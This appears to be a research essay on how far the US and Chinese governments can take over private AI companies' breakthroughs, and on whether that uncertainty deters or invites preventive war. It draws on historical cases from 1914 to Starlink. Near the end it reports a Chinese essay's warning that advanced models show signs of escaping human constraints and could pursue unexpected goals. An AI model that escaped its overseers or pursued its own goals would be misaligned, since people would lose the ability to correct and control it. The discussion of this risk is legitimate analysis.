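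This was the clearest use in 2026 of the power to stop a release. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 ready for the public and still had to withdraw it for almost three weeks. But the order gave the government no new way to use the model. Frequent orders like it might even reduce the American lead, since a company earns nothing from a model it cannot sell. The Cairo Review adds that foreign customers may turn to Chinese models if Washington can cut off American ones without warning.

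OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. This is weaker evidence of state power than the order to Anthropic, because OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns or expected an order if it refused. Either way, the government affected who could use the model at first, but not what OpenAI built or what the armed forces could do with it.

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. A single body might prevent a repeat of the spring, when one part of the Pentagon was using Anthropic's best model while another was trying to get rid of the company's products. But the announcement gives the government no new legal power to stop a release or make a company build something.

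### How Beijing steers its companies

Chinese officials can influence an AI company in many ways before any dispute becomes public. For example, the Communist Party invites the heads of leading firms to meetings with senior leaders, and state bodies have taken seats on some companies' boards.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how far Beijing could go in controlling technology companies during its crackdown between 2020 and 2022. Regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute and fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion. They also opened a cybersecurity investigation into the taxi app Didi immediately after it listed in the United States.

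Beijing also controls companies' access to the public. Rules from 2022 made companies register the algorithms that recommend content to users, and regulators later adapted the system to chatbots and similar models. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before opening it to everyone, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Registration therefore gives Beijing a routine power to stop a release, whereas Washington had to improvise one.

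Computing power and procurement work more as rewards. The Cairo Review describes a plan under which the government would buy and lease computing power, and monitor and distribute it nationally, while large state-owned companies build more of it. A company short of chips would then have a strong reason to take on projects officials want. Government bodies and state-owned firms are also important customers and can set requirements for the models they buy.

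China's security laws come closest to giving Beijing a general power to demand help from companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can also use cybersecurity reviews and data rules. No American law puts such a broad duty on companies. The argument for restraint starts from the fact that a legal duty to cooperate cannot make engineers inventive.

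The Cairo Review argues that Beijing prefers steering its AI companies to seizing them, because seizure would damage what makes them useful. The best Chinese developers depend on young researchers who could work elsewhere, open exchange with scientists abroad, and the freedom to experiment quickly. If the state took over a company, researchers might leave and managers might write reports for officials instead of improving models. The company could then fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Chinese policy documents point to the same worry, since they stress attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms.

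Beijing also has less need to seize a company, because it can get much of what it wants without changing the owner. If a company resisted, officials would begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions, according to the Cairo Review.

This is a persuasive account of Beijing's incentives, but leaders do not always protect a profitable industry. Singer and Sheehan note that during the crackdown the government destroyed private tutoring businesses worth tens of billions of dollars. They find that Beijing tends to tighten control when it feels technologically strong and loosen it when it feels behind.

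Beijing loosened its draft AI rules in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that American companies were ahead. The original draft would have required everything in a model's training data and answers to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Chinese scholars criticized it, and Baidu and other companies lobbied against it. Chinese companies can therefore bargain with the state, at least when the state needs them to catch up.

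If the pattern holds, a Chinese lead in AI would make Beijing more confident, and Beijing would tighten control over its companies just when they had technology worth using. Tighter control would help the state obtain the technology but might slow the companies that produced it. Singer and Sheehan are cautious about predictions, however, because China's technological confidence used to rise and fall with its economy, but recently it has grown while the economy has been weak.

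### Whether Beijing could use a lead sooner

One argument that Beijing could use a lead sooner than Washington is that it has more authority over its AI companies. A Chinese company is unlikely to publicly defy its country's defence ministry and then sue it, as Anthropic did in the United States. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese policy gives the state, not companies, the final say over military AI.

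The state has also spent years organizing the wider use of AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes a "new national system" in which the government builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. A national plan from August 2025 sets goals for AI use across the economy by 2027, 2030 and 2035. In testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, stressed China's strength in putting AI into physical products such as drones, vehicles and robots. If the most valuable military uses of AI need large numbers of machines, this strength could shorten the last step considerably.

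Many Chinese companies also publish their models for anyone to download. The Chinese armed forces can run these models on their own computers without the developer's consent or knowledge. Every other country's armed forces can do the same, so a published model gives Beijing no lead. To keep an advantage, a Chinese company would have to stop publishing its best models, and Beijing would then need the company's cooperation, as Washington needs that of American companies.

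The opposing case rests largely on computing power. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Running a model for many users takes computing power, as training it does, so a Chinese breakthrough might reach only a few users at first. ChinaTalk reported in early 2025 that China had added perhaps a million AI chips in the previous year, but had scattered them among many small clusters that often stood partly idle. Beijing could in principle order the owners to pool their chips, though moving them and rebuilding data centres would take time.

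Chinese AI companies may also have less experience with military work. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's leading AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American agencies already use several companies' models on classified networks. Secrecy may explain some of this difference, since Chinese companies have little reason to advertise such contracts.

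Writers also disagree about whether China's leaders are preparing for a breakthrough. The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has become an explicit goal of national policy, while Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI mainly as a tool for many industries. Part of the dispute is about translation, because the Chinese term that the Jamestown Foundation reads as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk cites an article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, that explained the term as AI able to do several kinds of task.

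ChinaTalk's evidence is from early 2025, and it warned that the situation could change. The Jamestown Foundation relies partly on later documents, but these are also mostly about spreading AI through industry and government. On balance, the documents show that Beijing wants advanced AI and is organizing to use it widely, but they are much weaker evidence that it has a plan for turning a sudden breakthrough into military power.

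### The two countries on the five steps

The table compares the two governments on the steps between a company's breakthrough and its use against another state.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the breakthrough exists | Voluntary access before release, and briefings by companies | Registration before public release, and regular political contact |
| Getting access to it | By agreement, or from a competitor | By instruction, or by downloading published models |
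| Having legal authority to use it as intended | Depends on contracts, and courts disagree about penalties for refusal | Few legal obstacles |
| Keeping the staff's cooperation | Engineers can resign or protest, though some reportedly work inside the NSA | Refusal is harder, but heavy control may drive talent away |
| Putting it to work in time | Fast for some cyber operations, slow where many systems must change | Strong in civilian use, with less computing power and little visible military experience |

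China's advantage over the United States is greatest in access and legal authority. Its advantage in learning of a breakthrough is smaller than it looks, because Chinese companies have to register a model only when they offer it to the public. A Chinese company, like an American one, could therefore keep a breakthrough to itself for a while.

There is little evidence from either country on how AI companies' staff would respond to government demands. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of Anthropic in March 2026. This shows that engineers may object to their government's demands even when their employers are doing business with it. Chinese engineers have fewer safe ways to object, so they might instead work more slowly or quit, which outsiders would find hard to measure.

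Invented figures can illustrate how these differences might combine. In the earlier example, Washington's q was about 0.20. Suppose a Chinese company took the lead and Beijing had a 0.95 chance of success on each of the first three steps, 0.8 on staff and 0.5 on putting the AI to work. Beijing's q would be about 0.34, and the rival would attack because that is above its threshold of 0.29. If a shortage of computing power lowered the chance on the final step to 0.4, q would be about 0.27 and the rival would wait.

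The American figures may also need to change in light of Mythos. For a cyber capability that a small team can use within weeks, Washington's chance on the last step might be 0.8 instead of 0.5. That would raise its q to about 0.32, even if it gained no new power over companies. The kind of capability a company discovers may therefore matter as much to a frightened rival as the political system the company operates under.

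## Earlier cases in which companies held decisive military assets

The estimates of q so far rest on invented figures and on events from a single year. The four older cases below provide a rough check. In each, private companies held something that governments thought important in war, and their home government wanted to use it or keep it from others. The companies were two British shipbuilders in 1914, the American manufacturer General Electric in 1919, the German aircraft maker Junkers in 1933, and the American rocket and satellite company SpaceX from 2022.

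### Two battleships in British shipyards

In the summer of 1914, the British companies Vickers and Armstrong were each finishing a battleship for the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans had ordered Vickers's ship, the Reşadiye, in 1911. Brazil had ordered Armstrong's, the Sultan Osman I, but could no longer afford it. *'Our Dear Reşadiye'* (Conlin, 2021) shows that the money for the ships came from loans by British, French and German banks and by Vickers itself, although in Turkish popular memory ordinary people paid for both with donations. When Britain took the Reşadiye, the Ottomans had paid only 36 per cent of its total cost, including interest.

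The ships alarmed Greece most. It had captured several Aegean islands from the Ottomans in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and the new ships would make the Ottoman navy strong enough to retake the islands. Greek planners considered starting a war before the ships arrived, partly hoping that Britain would then cancel the delivery. According to Miller's *Superior Force*, a British naval attaché warned that the Greek navy might sink the ships on their way out, even without its government's approval. Instead of going to war, Greece bought two outdated battleships from the United States for more than they had cost to build.

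Russia was also worried about the growth of the Ottoman navy and complained to London in May 1914. British officials privately believed they could do little. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, had already tried to influence the sale of the Brazilian ship. In August 1913 he asked Brazil's bankers to discourage any sale, and in December he let them know that he would not object to Greece as the buyer. Brazil sold the ship to the Ottomans anyway. *Keeping the Germans Out of the Straits* (Seligmann, 2016) quotes a Foreign Office official who wrote that the Russians might struggle to believe the government was "powerless in the matter". A more senior official, Eyre Crowe, agreed.

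Britain did not try equally hard to stop both ships. Seligmann finds that the navy valued the Vickers and Armstrong contract as a way to keep German influence out of the Ottoman navy. But Churchill's failure with the Brazilian ship suggests that informal pressure could do little to stop a private sale in peacetime.

About nine weeks later, with war in Europe close, Crowe told the navy that the Sultan Osman was taking on coal and would soon sail. *The Impact of the Confiscation of the Turkish Dreadnoughts* (Richter, 2013) traces the British decisions day by day. On July 29, Churchill wrote that the builders should delay the ships by every means. On July 30, Crowe advised the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, to let the navy do what it thought best, and Grey agreed. That day, Grey also told the House of Commons that the two companies had negotiated their agreement to rebuild the Ottoman dockyards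 privately and that the government had taken no part (Hansard, 1914).

The cabinet approved the seizure on July 31. British sailors boarded the Reşadiye that day to stop Ottoman sailors from raising their flag. By August 3, the day before Britain entered the war, the government had seized both ships and offered to take over the contracts and repay what the Ottomans had spent. The Foreign Office had reportedly warned Churchill that such a seizure had no precedent in peacetime.

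The process took only five days because the ships were finished or nearly so, the Royal Navy already knew how to use battleships, and the builders only had to leave the ships where they were. Both ships later fought for Britain at the Battle of Jutland.

The seizure outraged people across the Ottoman Empire, which entered the war on Germany's side about three months later. Richter considers the seizure one of the main reasons. Conlin calls it only a contributing factor, and his case is stronger because Ottoman leaders signed a secret alliance with Germany on August 2 and spent months deciding whether to act on it. They had also foreseen the danger, and in April 1914 the navy minister demanded firmer assurances that Britain could not seize the ships he had just ordered.

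Churchill later offered £1,000 a day for the ships if the Ottomans stayed neutral and sent home the crews of two German warships that had taken refuge with them, but this did not repair the damage. Richter writes that Enver, the war minister, rejected the offer, but the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1914) describes a telegram reporting that he reacted favourably. In September the Ottomans offered to sell the ships, and the British navy refused to pay during the war. Hansard (1925) records a member of the House of Lords still complaining that Britain had seized the ships and refused to pay for them.

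The historian Sean McMeekin has argued that Ottoman naval expansion helped push Russia into war in 1914. If he is right, privately built weapons helped cause a preventive war between great powers. But his argument depends on the Ottomans having five modern battleships on order, and Seligmann shows that they had two. Russia responded to the Ottoman expansion by expanding its own Black Sea shipbuilding, which would have needed several more years of peace to produce results.

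### General Electric's radio transmitter

At the end of the First World War, General Electric owned the best technology for long-distance radio, the Alexanderson alternator, which generated radio waves powerful enough to carry messages reliably across the Atlantic. The British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of it. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) reports that Marconi offered about $3 million for 24 transmitters and then added $1 million towards development costs.

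British companies already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and American naval officers feared that the deal would give Britain a monopoly over world communications. Although Marconi was a private company, they assumed that its control of radio would serve British power. Rear Admiral William Bullard, who ran naval communications, wanted the new technology to stay "in the hands of American citizens" (quoted in Merrill, *Radio Corporation of America (RCA) Origin and the Navy*).

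The navy had no obvious legal means of stopping the sale, so it relied on persuasion. On April 4, 1919, Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the navy, asked General Electric to consult the department before reaching an agreement. Bullard and a colleague met the company's leaders on April 7 and 8 and appealed to the directors' patriotism. The directors voted to end the talks with Marconi. Bullard also told Owen Young, one of the directors, that President Woodrow Wilson was personally concerned. How much Wilson had done is uncertain, because nobody looked into it until 1929, when both he and Bullard were dead.

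General Electric had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and now had no buyer. The navy suggested that the company set up its own international radio service and helped it draft a charter. In the draft, the navy promised to ask Congress to grant the new company a monopoly. But when Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, returned from Europe, he hesitated to approve a monopoly without consulting the cabinet and Congress.

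General Electric went ahead without him. On September 5 it bought the British-held shares in Marconi's American subsidiary. The British owners sold partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on October 17. Under its rules, only American citizens could be directors, and foreigners could hold no more than 20 per cent of the voting stock. Bullard attended most of its early meetings to present the government's views.

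Stopping the sale took two days of meetings, and creating an American company that could run the service took about six months. But the navy gained no new military capability. According to Invention & Technology, it had already used General Electric's transmitter during the war, at a station in New Brunswick, New Jersey, that gave the United States dependable contact with its allies. The 1919 intervention kept the technology from a foreign company, much as the June 2026 export controls kept Anthropic's models from foreign users.

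The navy also kept little influence over the business it had helped to create. Howeth thinks the navy's control of national radio policy began to shrink rapidly when Daniels failed to support his officers. Within 30 months, Young said he knew of no government department that could speak with authority on radio.

Marconi accepted the outcome and agreed before the end of 1919 to exchange messages with RCA. This is weak evidence of how a frightened rival would behave, because Britain and the United States had just fought on the same side and Marconi's shareholders were paid.

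### Hugo Junkers's patents and factories

Hugo Junkers was a German engineer who pioneered all-metal aircraft. He controlled his own companies and patents, but by 1932 the business was close to bankruptcy. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his government planned a large air force, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Its aviation officials, led by Hermann Göring, wanted Junkers's factories but did not trust Junkers, who had liberal views and preferred civil aviation.

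The German authorities threatened to prosecute Hugo Junkers for treason. He signed over his patents in June 1933 and a majority of the shares in his aircraft and engine companies in October. They kept him away from his factories in Dessau and put him under house arrest. He died in February 1935, and his widow gave up the remaining shares.

The state therefore got the patents about four months after Hitler took office and control of the companies after almost nine. The new air force soon used the Junkers Ju 52, a transport plane and airliner, as a stopgap bomber. Engineers who had worked under Junkers developed the Ju 87 dive bomber, which first flew in 1935.

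Of the four cases, Junkers is the strongest evidence that a seizure need not ruin an innovative company. The company lost its founder but kept producing advanced aircraft. However, the new owner had money and large orders for an industry that had been short of both, and engineers who disliked the change had few other places in Germany to build aircraft. Today's leading AI researchers have many more employers to choose from, though a government that could offer them enough computing power might still keep a good number of them.

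Foreign governments responded to German rearmament as a whole. Britain announced a large expansion of its air force in July 1934. According to some accounts, Poland's leader, Józef Piłsudski, sounded out France about a preventive war in 1933, though historians dispute this. Little evidence suggests that either government cared who owned Junkers. If anything, civilian aircraft made rearmament easier to hide, since an airliner that could carry bombs looked harmless. Germany did not openly acknowledge its air force until March 1935.

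### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX owns and runs Starlink, a network of satellites that provides internet access almost anywhere on Earth. As Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, hackers disabled many of the modems that connected Ukrainian users to another satellite network. Two days later a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, for help. Musk replied within hours that Starlink was active in Ukraine, and the first terminals arrived on February 28. The Ukrainian army was soon using the service to direct artillery and drones.

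The US government wanted Ukraine to have Starlink and helped pay for terminals, and the service was working there within days of Russia's 2022 invasion. But SpaceX decided where it worked. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a sea drone attack on Russian warships. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk gave the impression that he had switched off existing coverage, which Isaacson later corrected. In 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

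That autumn SpaceX also told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for the service indefinitely. The Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink in Ukraine in June 2023, about 15 months after the service began there. It kept the terms secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far the Pentagon can overrule SpaceX on coverage.

Russia treated Starlink as a military threat even though a company owned it. Russian forces tried to jam its signals, and in October 2022 a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that commercial satellites used in the war could become legitimate targets. That spring, Chinese military researchers had published a paper calling for ways to disable or destroy Starlink satellites if they threatened China's security.

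Russia has not openly attacked the Starlink satellites themselves. Private ownership might be one reason. Simpler reasons are that destroying a few of the thousands of satellites would achieve little and that the United States might retaliate. Russia could also put pressure on the owner, Elon Musk. Isaacson writes that Musk feared nuclear retaliation if Ukraine attacked Crimea, partly because of a conversation with Russia's ambassador.

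### Speed, and whether rivals waited

| Asset | Owner or builder | How the home government acted | Time taken | Foreign reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two battleships | Armstrong and Vickers, building for the Ottomans | Sent sailors aboard and took over the ships | 5 days | Greece considered war before delivery, and the seizure angered the Ottomans |
| Long-distance radio | General Electric | Persuaded the company to refuse a foreign buyer | 2 days to stop the sale, 6 months to found RCA | Marconi sold its American shares and cooperated |
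| Aircraft patents and factories | Hugo Junkers | Threatened the owner with prosecution | 4 months for the patents, 9 for the companies | Britain expanded its air force in response to wider rearmament |
| Satellite internet | SpaceX | Relied on the company's consent, then signed a contract | Days for the service, 15 months for the contract | Russia jammed signals and threatened commercial satellites |

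Governments moved fastest when they needed the least from the company. Britain needed only two objects, and the US Navy needed only for General Electric to turn down a sale. Germany needed a working manufacturer, which took months to acquire. The US government took more than a year to get a contract for a service that SpaceX had to keep running. Britain could skip one of the five steps between a company's breakthrough and its use by a government, which is getting the staff's cooperation.

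These differences in speed would matter a great deal if an AI lead were short. If a company were six months ahead of every foreign rival, a government that took over its technology as fast as Britain took the battleships would use up only about 3 per cent of that lead. If the government took nine months, as Germany did, rivals would catch up before it finished.

An AI company has features of both kinds of asset. Someone could copy a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, in much less than nine months. A government that needed only that model and had the computers to run it might move almost as fast as Britain did. To stay ahead, the government would also need the people who build the next model, and they are much harder to seize than a ship or a patent.

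None of the foreign governments in these cases clearly treated private ownership as a reason to wait. Greece was not reassured that the builders still owned the battleships, because it expected the Ottoman state to take possession on a known date. The US Navy feared Marconi although it was a private company, and Russia threatened satellites that belonged to SpaceX. But private ownership did give worried governments more options. Greece could buy ships of its own, Russia could ask London to intervene over the battleships, and the navy could offer General Electric an alternative to dealing with Marconi. These options may have made force less attractive, even if private ownership did little to reduce the fear.

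These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often governments succeed. Historians are more likely to write about a dramatic seizure than about a company that quietly refused its government and faced no consequences. The cases also come from very different political systems, and two of them took place during a war or just before one.

The stakes in these cases were also lower than in most writing about AGI. Churchill put Britain's lead over Germany at only seven modern battleships, so two more were valuable, but nobody expected them to decide the war alone. Radio, aircraft and satellite internet also strengthened armed forces, but they were not expected to make one state dominant. A rival that expected AI to give one state that dominance would have more reason to act early and less reason to rely on a company's independence.

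A rival would also have less idea of how long it could wait. Greece knew roughly when the battleships would be ready because anyone could see them being built in the shipyards. An AI company's breakthrough has no delivery date, so the rival would have to guess both when the company will have it and how soon the home government could use it.

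## Does doubt about a rival government's control calm or provoke?

A rival government can learn much of what American companies have built, but it cannot know how much of it Washington could use in a conflict. This doubt might make the rival more patient, because Washington may be able to use too little to threaten it, or more dangerous, because it cannot rule out that Washington could use everything. Scholars have defended versions of both views, mostly by reasoning from theory and older cases. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether frightened leaders weigh the likely outcomes or plan only for the worst one.

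### Why doubt might persuade a rival to wait

The case for patience starts from Mueller's remark, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that China's leaders might doubt Washington's control over a private company's AGI. Mueller raises this possibility in one sentence and gives no evidence of what Chinese leaders think. A Chinese government content to follow the Americans would put its effort into espionage, and an attack could destroy the research it hoped to steal.

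The argument that doubt about a government's control calms its rival has four premises. First, the rival fears a company's lead mainly because of what the government could do with it. Second, if the government might fail to use the lead, the rival should expect a smaller shift in power. Third, an attack would harm the rival too, whether or not its fear was justified. Fourth, a rival that waits may learn more before it loses the chance to act.

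The second premise is the reasoning behind the threshold for q, which was about 0.29 in the two-period example. A rival may also gain by waiting for information. If it thinks q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6, the average is 0.30, just above the threshold, so a rival that had to decide at once would attack, for a payoff of 1.5. If it could learn the true value of q first, it would keep the peace when q was 0 and get 1.7. It could still attack when q was 0.6, though the delay might have reduced its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.75 and the payoff to 1.4. Waiting would then be worth 1.55 on average, more than the 1.5 from attacking at once.

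In this example, waiting is the better choice for the rival as long as it learns the truth before its chance of winning drops below 0.7. If q is 0.6, that chance is falling toward 0.38, so the rival has to learn the truth in roughly the first quarter of the decline.

American openness makes this more plausible. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, foreign governments could follow the dispute in the press and read the court rulings. The losses Anthropic reported make it hard to dismiss the dispute as staged. But news of the NSA's work with Mythos came from anonymous sources, and a better-kept secret might not come out until the rival had lost its chance to act.

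Doubt about control also adds to other doubts. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists three: an adversary may not be sure that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. A rival that assigned a probability of 0.7 to each of these propositions, and to Washington's control over its companies, would see only a 24 per cent chance of the outcome it feared.

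A rival that holds off on war can still act to contain the other side. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. The declining state can adopt limited containment, meaning measures short of war that hold the rising state back. A hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes a more believable signal of friendly goals. In the model, these signals are informative enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large, and preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own.

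The model deals with doubt about a government's goals, not about its control of companies. A hostile government with little control over its companies today might have firm control next year. Still, under either kind of doubt, a rival could take the middle course by restricting trade, stealing technology or speeding up its own research while it watched how Washington treated American companies.

### Why doubt might frighten a rival instead

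Average outcomes may be a poor guide to how leaders think when they fear for the survival of their state. A simple formula in an appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* shows why. Let c be the rival's loss from a preventive war and V its loss if the United States used a decisive advantage against it. The rival refrains from war only if the probability of the United States using its advantage this way is no greater than c ÷ V. If V is 100 times as large as c, a probability just above 1 per cent is enough for the rival to attack. The paper uses the formula for the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, but the same reasoning applies to the chance that a government gains control of a company's lead.

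The earlier threshold of 0.29 was much higher because the example limited how much the rival could lose. Leaders who believe everything is at stake would get little comfort from a dispute involving the companies that reduced the probability of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent.

The Iraq War is the best-known recent case. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, argue that the United States invaded in 2003 mainly to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. After the September 11 attacks, officials no longer trusted the intelligence agencies to detect threats in time. They treated unlikely but catastrophic events as if they were certain, an approach attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney and later called the "one percent doctrine". The United States demanded proof that Iraq had disarmed. Saddam Hussein agreed in September 2002 to readmit United Nations inspectors, but their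 findings were ambiguous, and the United States attacked. Iraq turned out to have no nuclear weapons.

The Bush administration did not attack North Korea, which really did have a nuclear weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro explain that North Korea could have done terrible damage with its conventional forces, whereas the administration expected fairly low losses from a war against Iraq. An attack on the United States over AI would be more like attacking North Korea, only far worse. Fear raises V in the formula, but nuclear weapons also raise c.

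Foreign officials could also suspect that private ownership hides government control. If they read that the NSA was using Mythos during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, they could conclude that public quarrels reveal little about secret cooperation. They would be partly right, because the dispute was not about offensive cyber operations.

A rival might prefer a lead that Washington fully controlled, because it can threaten or bargain with a government but has less influence over a foreign company and none over an AI system that has escaped its developers. *Digital Disintegration* (2025), an essay in the journal *International Organization*, argues that the authority of the leading AI companies lies outside state control, and that states' efforts to confront it are splitting the digital world. This supports the claim that private power worries governments, but the essay describes them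 responding with regulation and separation rather than war.

### Hidden arming and hidden control

The Iraq case is an application of the general model in Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014). Earlier theories tended to treat shifts in power as events that happen to states, as when one economy outgrows another. In this model, a state causes the shift by choosing to arm. It pays the cost immediately but becomes stronger only later, which gives its adversary time to attack.

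If a state's adversary can see everything it does, the two stay at peace. The adversary can threaten to attack as soon as the state begins to arm, and the threat is believable because the adversary would be better off attacking than letting the balance of power shift. If the state armed, it would pay for weapons and be attacked before they were ready, so it decides not to arm, however large the possible gain.

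A state may arm in secret and present its new strength as an accomplished fact if its adversary might miss the signs. The adversary knows this, so finding no evidence does not reassure it. Always waiting for proof would encourage the state to arm secretly, so the adversary may attack on suspicion, and sometimes it will attack a state that has not armed. War is more likely when the adversary's information is poor and when the feared shift in power is large compared with the losses a preventive war would bring.

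The political scientist David Lake thinks biases and self-delusion helped cause the Iraq War, because Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. Debs and Monteiro dispute this account. If Lake is right, even good information about an American company's independence might not calm a government that had already made up its mind.

AI differs from the model in that a company's investment is much easier to see than its government's control over it. Much of the investment is public, since the company announces new data centres, raises money from investors and releases AI systems that anyone can test. The government's control depends on classified contracts, private conversations and what the company would do if officials gave it an order.

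Private control of AI weakens the threat of war that keeps the peace in the model, because a rival cannot plausibly threaten war over every new data centre when companies build most of them for civilian customers. The rival would have to make its threat conditional on a government takeover of those companies, which might be hard to detect.

The delay could also be much shorter. In the model, the adversary has time to act because weapons take time to build. An AI company would have done most of that work before its government stepped in, as the British shipbuilders had in 1914. A rival that waited for clear signs of state control might have almost no time to respond.

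Saddam Hussein knew whether Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme and could in principle have proved that it did not, but the US government does not know for certain how Anthropic's or OpenAI's engineers would respond to a request to help attack another country. Even an honest government could not settle a rival's doubts, so inspections of the kind that failed in Iraq would help even less. The uncertainty could also calm the rival, because a government that is unsure of its own companies is in a poor position to plan a sudden gain in power in secret.

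### How Chinese writers see American companies

The calming argument depends on a rival distinguishing between American companies and the American state. The best evidence on whether Chinese officials do so comes from Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University. Its third paper examines the Chinese military's response to AlphaGo, a program released by Google DeepMind in 2016 that played the board game Go better than any human.

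Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and used the synthetic control method to estimate AlphaGo's effect on them. The method combines other data series into a comparison that closely matches the real series before an event. Any gap that opens between the two afterwards is an estimate of the event's effect. Xiao found that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in the Chinese military's publications on AI, and calls it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

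Xiao also read Chinese researchers' publications closely to see how they interpreted AlphaGo, and concluded that they took DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power in AI. In a passage that *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes, Xiao writes that these researchers saw private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities". Yet DeepMind worked in London and, around that time, refused to do military work. If Chinese researchers credited the US government with DeepMind's achievement, a quarrel over contract terms would probably not have reassured them.

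The study is limited evidence about war. Military researchers do not decide whether to attack, and they may have stressed the American threat to get money for their own projects. They also wrote long before Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon. The Chinese military responded to AlphaGo with more research, which is an ordinary reaction to a rival's success. The habit of crediting a country with its companies' work also exists in the United States, where the national security site Lawfare described AlphaGo as a demonstration of the sophistication of US AI.

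American officials have had similar trouble with Chinese companies. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, traces how U.S. export controls have changed since the 1990s. The United States used to approve sales of sensitive technology to Chinese civilian users and refuse sales that would significantly help the military. As the Chinese state drew private companies and the military closer together, American officials found it harder to tell civilian buyers from military ones. In October 2022 they restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole.

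Kot warns that a single case cannot prove the theory. But in this case, a government could not tell how far its rival controlled private companies and became more hostile as a result, though it stopped short of war. Another of Xiao's papers helps explain the timing. It argues that states often impose sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage, not when they have the most. On this account, the United States restricted chip sales because China was getting closer to making its own chips. A state that expects to lose its advantage can therefore turn to economic coercion instead of attacking.

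Evidence of how Beijing read Washington's disputes with AI companies in 2026 is mostly indirect. The Cairo Review argues that American companies encourage China to see them as part of a national security project when they warn that AI could be catastrophic and also call for the United States to stay far ahead. Beijing might then treat every link between a company and the government as evidence of a plan to contain China. This is an outside analyst's judgement, but it fits one event that spring. Mythos, a private company's product, became a matter for heads of state within about six weeks and was the main reason the two governments considered a dialogue on advanced AI at their May summit in Beijing.

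In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan. It names no American company and does not discuss the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It accuses "individual countries" of turning AI into a security issue and a tool, imposing repeated export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It too treats private companies as part of their countries' strength, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large AI models and 86 per cent of AI start-ups.

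The essay uses its strongest language about AI that nobody controls. Qing Yuan warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest statement on the subject in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. jacquesthibs adds that the warning may be only the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers take the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

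*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) provides some support for the idea that an American lead in AI could frighten Beijing if Washington doesn't control it. American companies have added to that fear. According to the essay, warnings from Anthropic's researchers attracted attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. But Qing Yuan argues that these dangers cross borders too quickly for any country to manage alone, and calls for international cooperation. A government that held this view would have reason to press Washington to control its companies more tightly, even though that would also raise q.

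### Kreps's case against ambiguity

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, argues that doubt is the main danger, whereas the calming argument treats it as useful. She expects a long period before AGI arrives when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed or what they intend. Kreps builds on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell whether a new capability is defensive or offensive assume the worst, and may strike before they fall behind.

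Kreps thinks private companies make this worse. Governments could count nuclear missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in data, private code and companies' own computers. Companies also follow their own timetables and incentives, so a careless move by one could start a crisis that no government had planned. A government would also find it harder to signal its intentions when it did not control the technology.

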